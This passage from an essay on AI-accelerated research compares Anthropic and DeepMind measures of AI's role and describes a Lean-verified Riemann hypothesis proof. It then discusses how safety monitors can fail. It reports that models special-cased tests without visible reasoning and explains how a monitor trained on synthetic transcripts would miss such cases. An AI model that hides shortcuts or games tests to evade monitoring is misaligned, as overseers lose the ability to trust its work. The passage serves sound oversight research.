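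DeepMind's figure counts code changes, and a change falls into the 88% if a person steered it at all. If an engineer asks an agent to speed up a program that loads training data, and redirects it once when it starts on the wrong part, Anthropic's method could rate the task as led by AI, while DeepMind's could count the change in the 88%. The two methods also cover different work, because deciding which model to train next may be a task at Anthropic but isn't a code change.

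Neither Anthropic's estimate nor DeepMind's figure shows whether the AI made good choices. Anthropic's estimate depends on a Claude model rating work by Claude models, and it might overstate Claude's role. DeepMind's figure avoids that problem if it comes from records of who did what, but counting changes gives a one-line correction the same weight as a redesign.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to assess whether this delegation speeds up research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to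 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis, and much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

METR found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. AI assistance can therefore speed up research considerably while people still choose its direction.

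Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's research as a whole, though AI had automated some parts. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that by late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing progress since the report, or using a looser standard than the report did.

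### A correct proof in two lengths

Mathematical work can be checked much better than most research. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

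A version with only 76,000 lines appeared on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed it too.

Lean's check is stronger than any test suite because it covers every case. Yet it gives the same result for two proofs, one more than 200 times as long as the other. Someone who read a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years for the long version and two weeks for the short one. A mathematician looking for an idea to reuse has far less to search through in the short version, though it isn't necessarily clearer.

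The line counts don't show who or what shortened the proof. The short version is evidence of something close to architectural judgment if Claude decided how to reorganize the argument, but not if a person did or if a simple program deleted repeated steps. Unless the work began before the release, software probably did most of the writing, because five days is too short for people to write 76,000 lines by hand. But a person could still have chosen the structure.

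People also chose the problem. Mathematicians had wanted this proof for more than 160 years, and Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The case shows how much people can delegate when they have a precise statement and a reliable check. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

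### Safety research that misses its purpose

AI safety research rarely has such a precise statement to check against, so researchers may accept work that passes every check but doesn't do what they needed. Suppose a team asks agents to build a monitor that detects when a coding agent hides a shortcut from its user. The agents have a model write 1,000 example transcripts, half with a hidden shortcut. The monitor catches 98% of the shortcuts. The code works, the statistics are right, and nobody cheated.

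The dishonest agents in the invented transcripts discuss their plans before acting, but real agents may not. In Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually wrote no visible text when they special-cased a test. A monitor that had learned to look for suspicious remarks would miss such cases, and the team would not be able to tell from its results.

The TasteVal tasks with hidden scoring produced a milder version of this problem. Without an official score, the models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5 more often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Jaffe and Sherburn could spot the poor tests because they had the real scores, but a safety team often has nothing equivalent to check against.

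The mistake may also stay hidden after the team starts using the monitor. Customers eventually complain about a faulty change to the online shop, but a monitor that misses hidden shortcuts reports few incidents, just as a good monitor would if the agents were honest. The L in the delegation rule could then include the harm from releasing an unsafe model, which may far outweigh the hours saved.

People therefore have to check whether the work is correct and whether the evidence supports the safety claim. Before the agents begin, someone could write down what the monitor has to detect and which result would show it fails. A separate group could then test the monitor on real incidents, or on shortcuts that people have planted in realistic work.

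People also have to check a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most urgent go to people, according to IT之家. Reading those 50 shows whether the most urgent flags are justified, but not what the monitor missed. If one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contains a problem, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including even one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 3,000, and the reviewers also have to recognize the problem.
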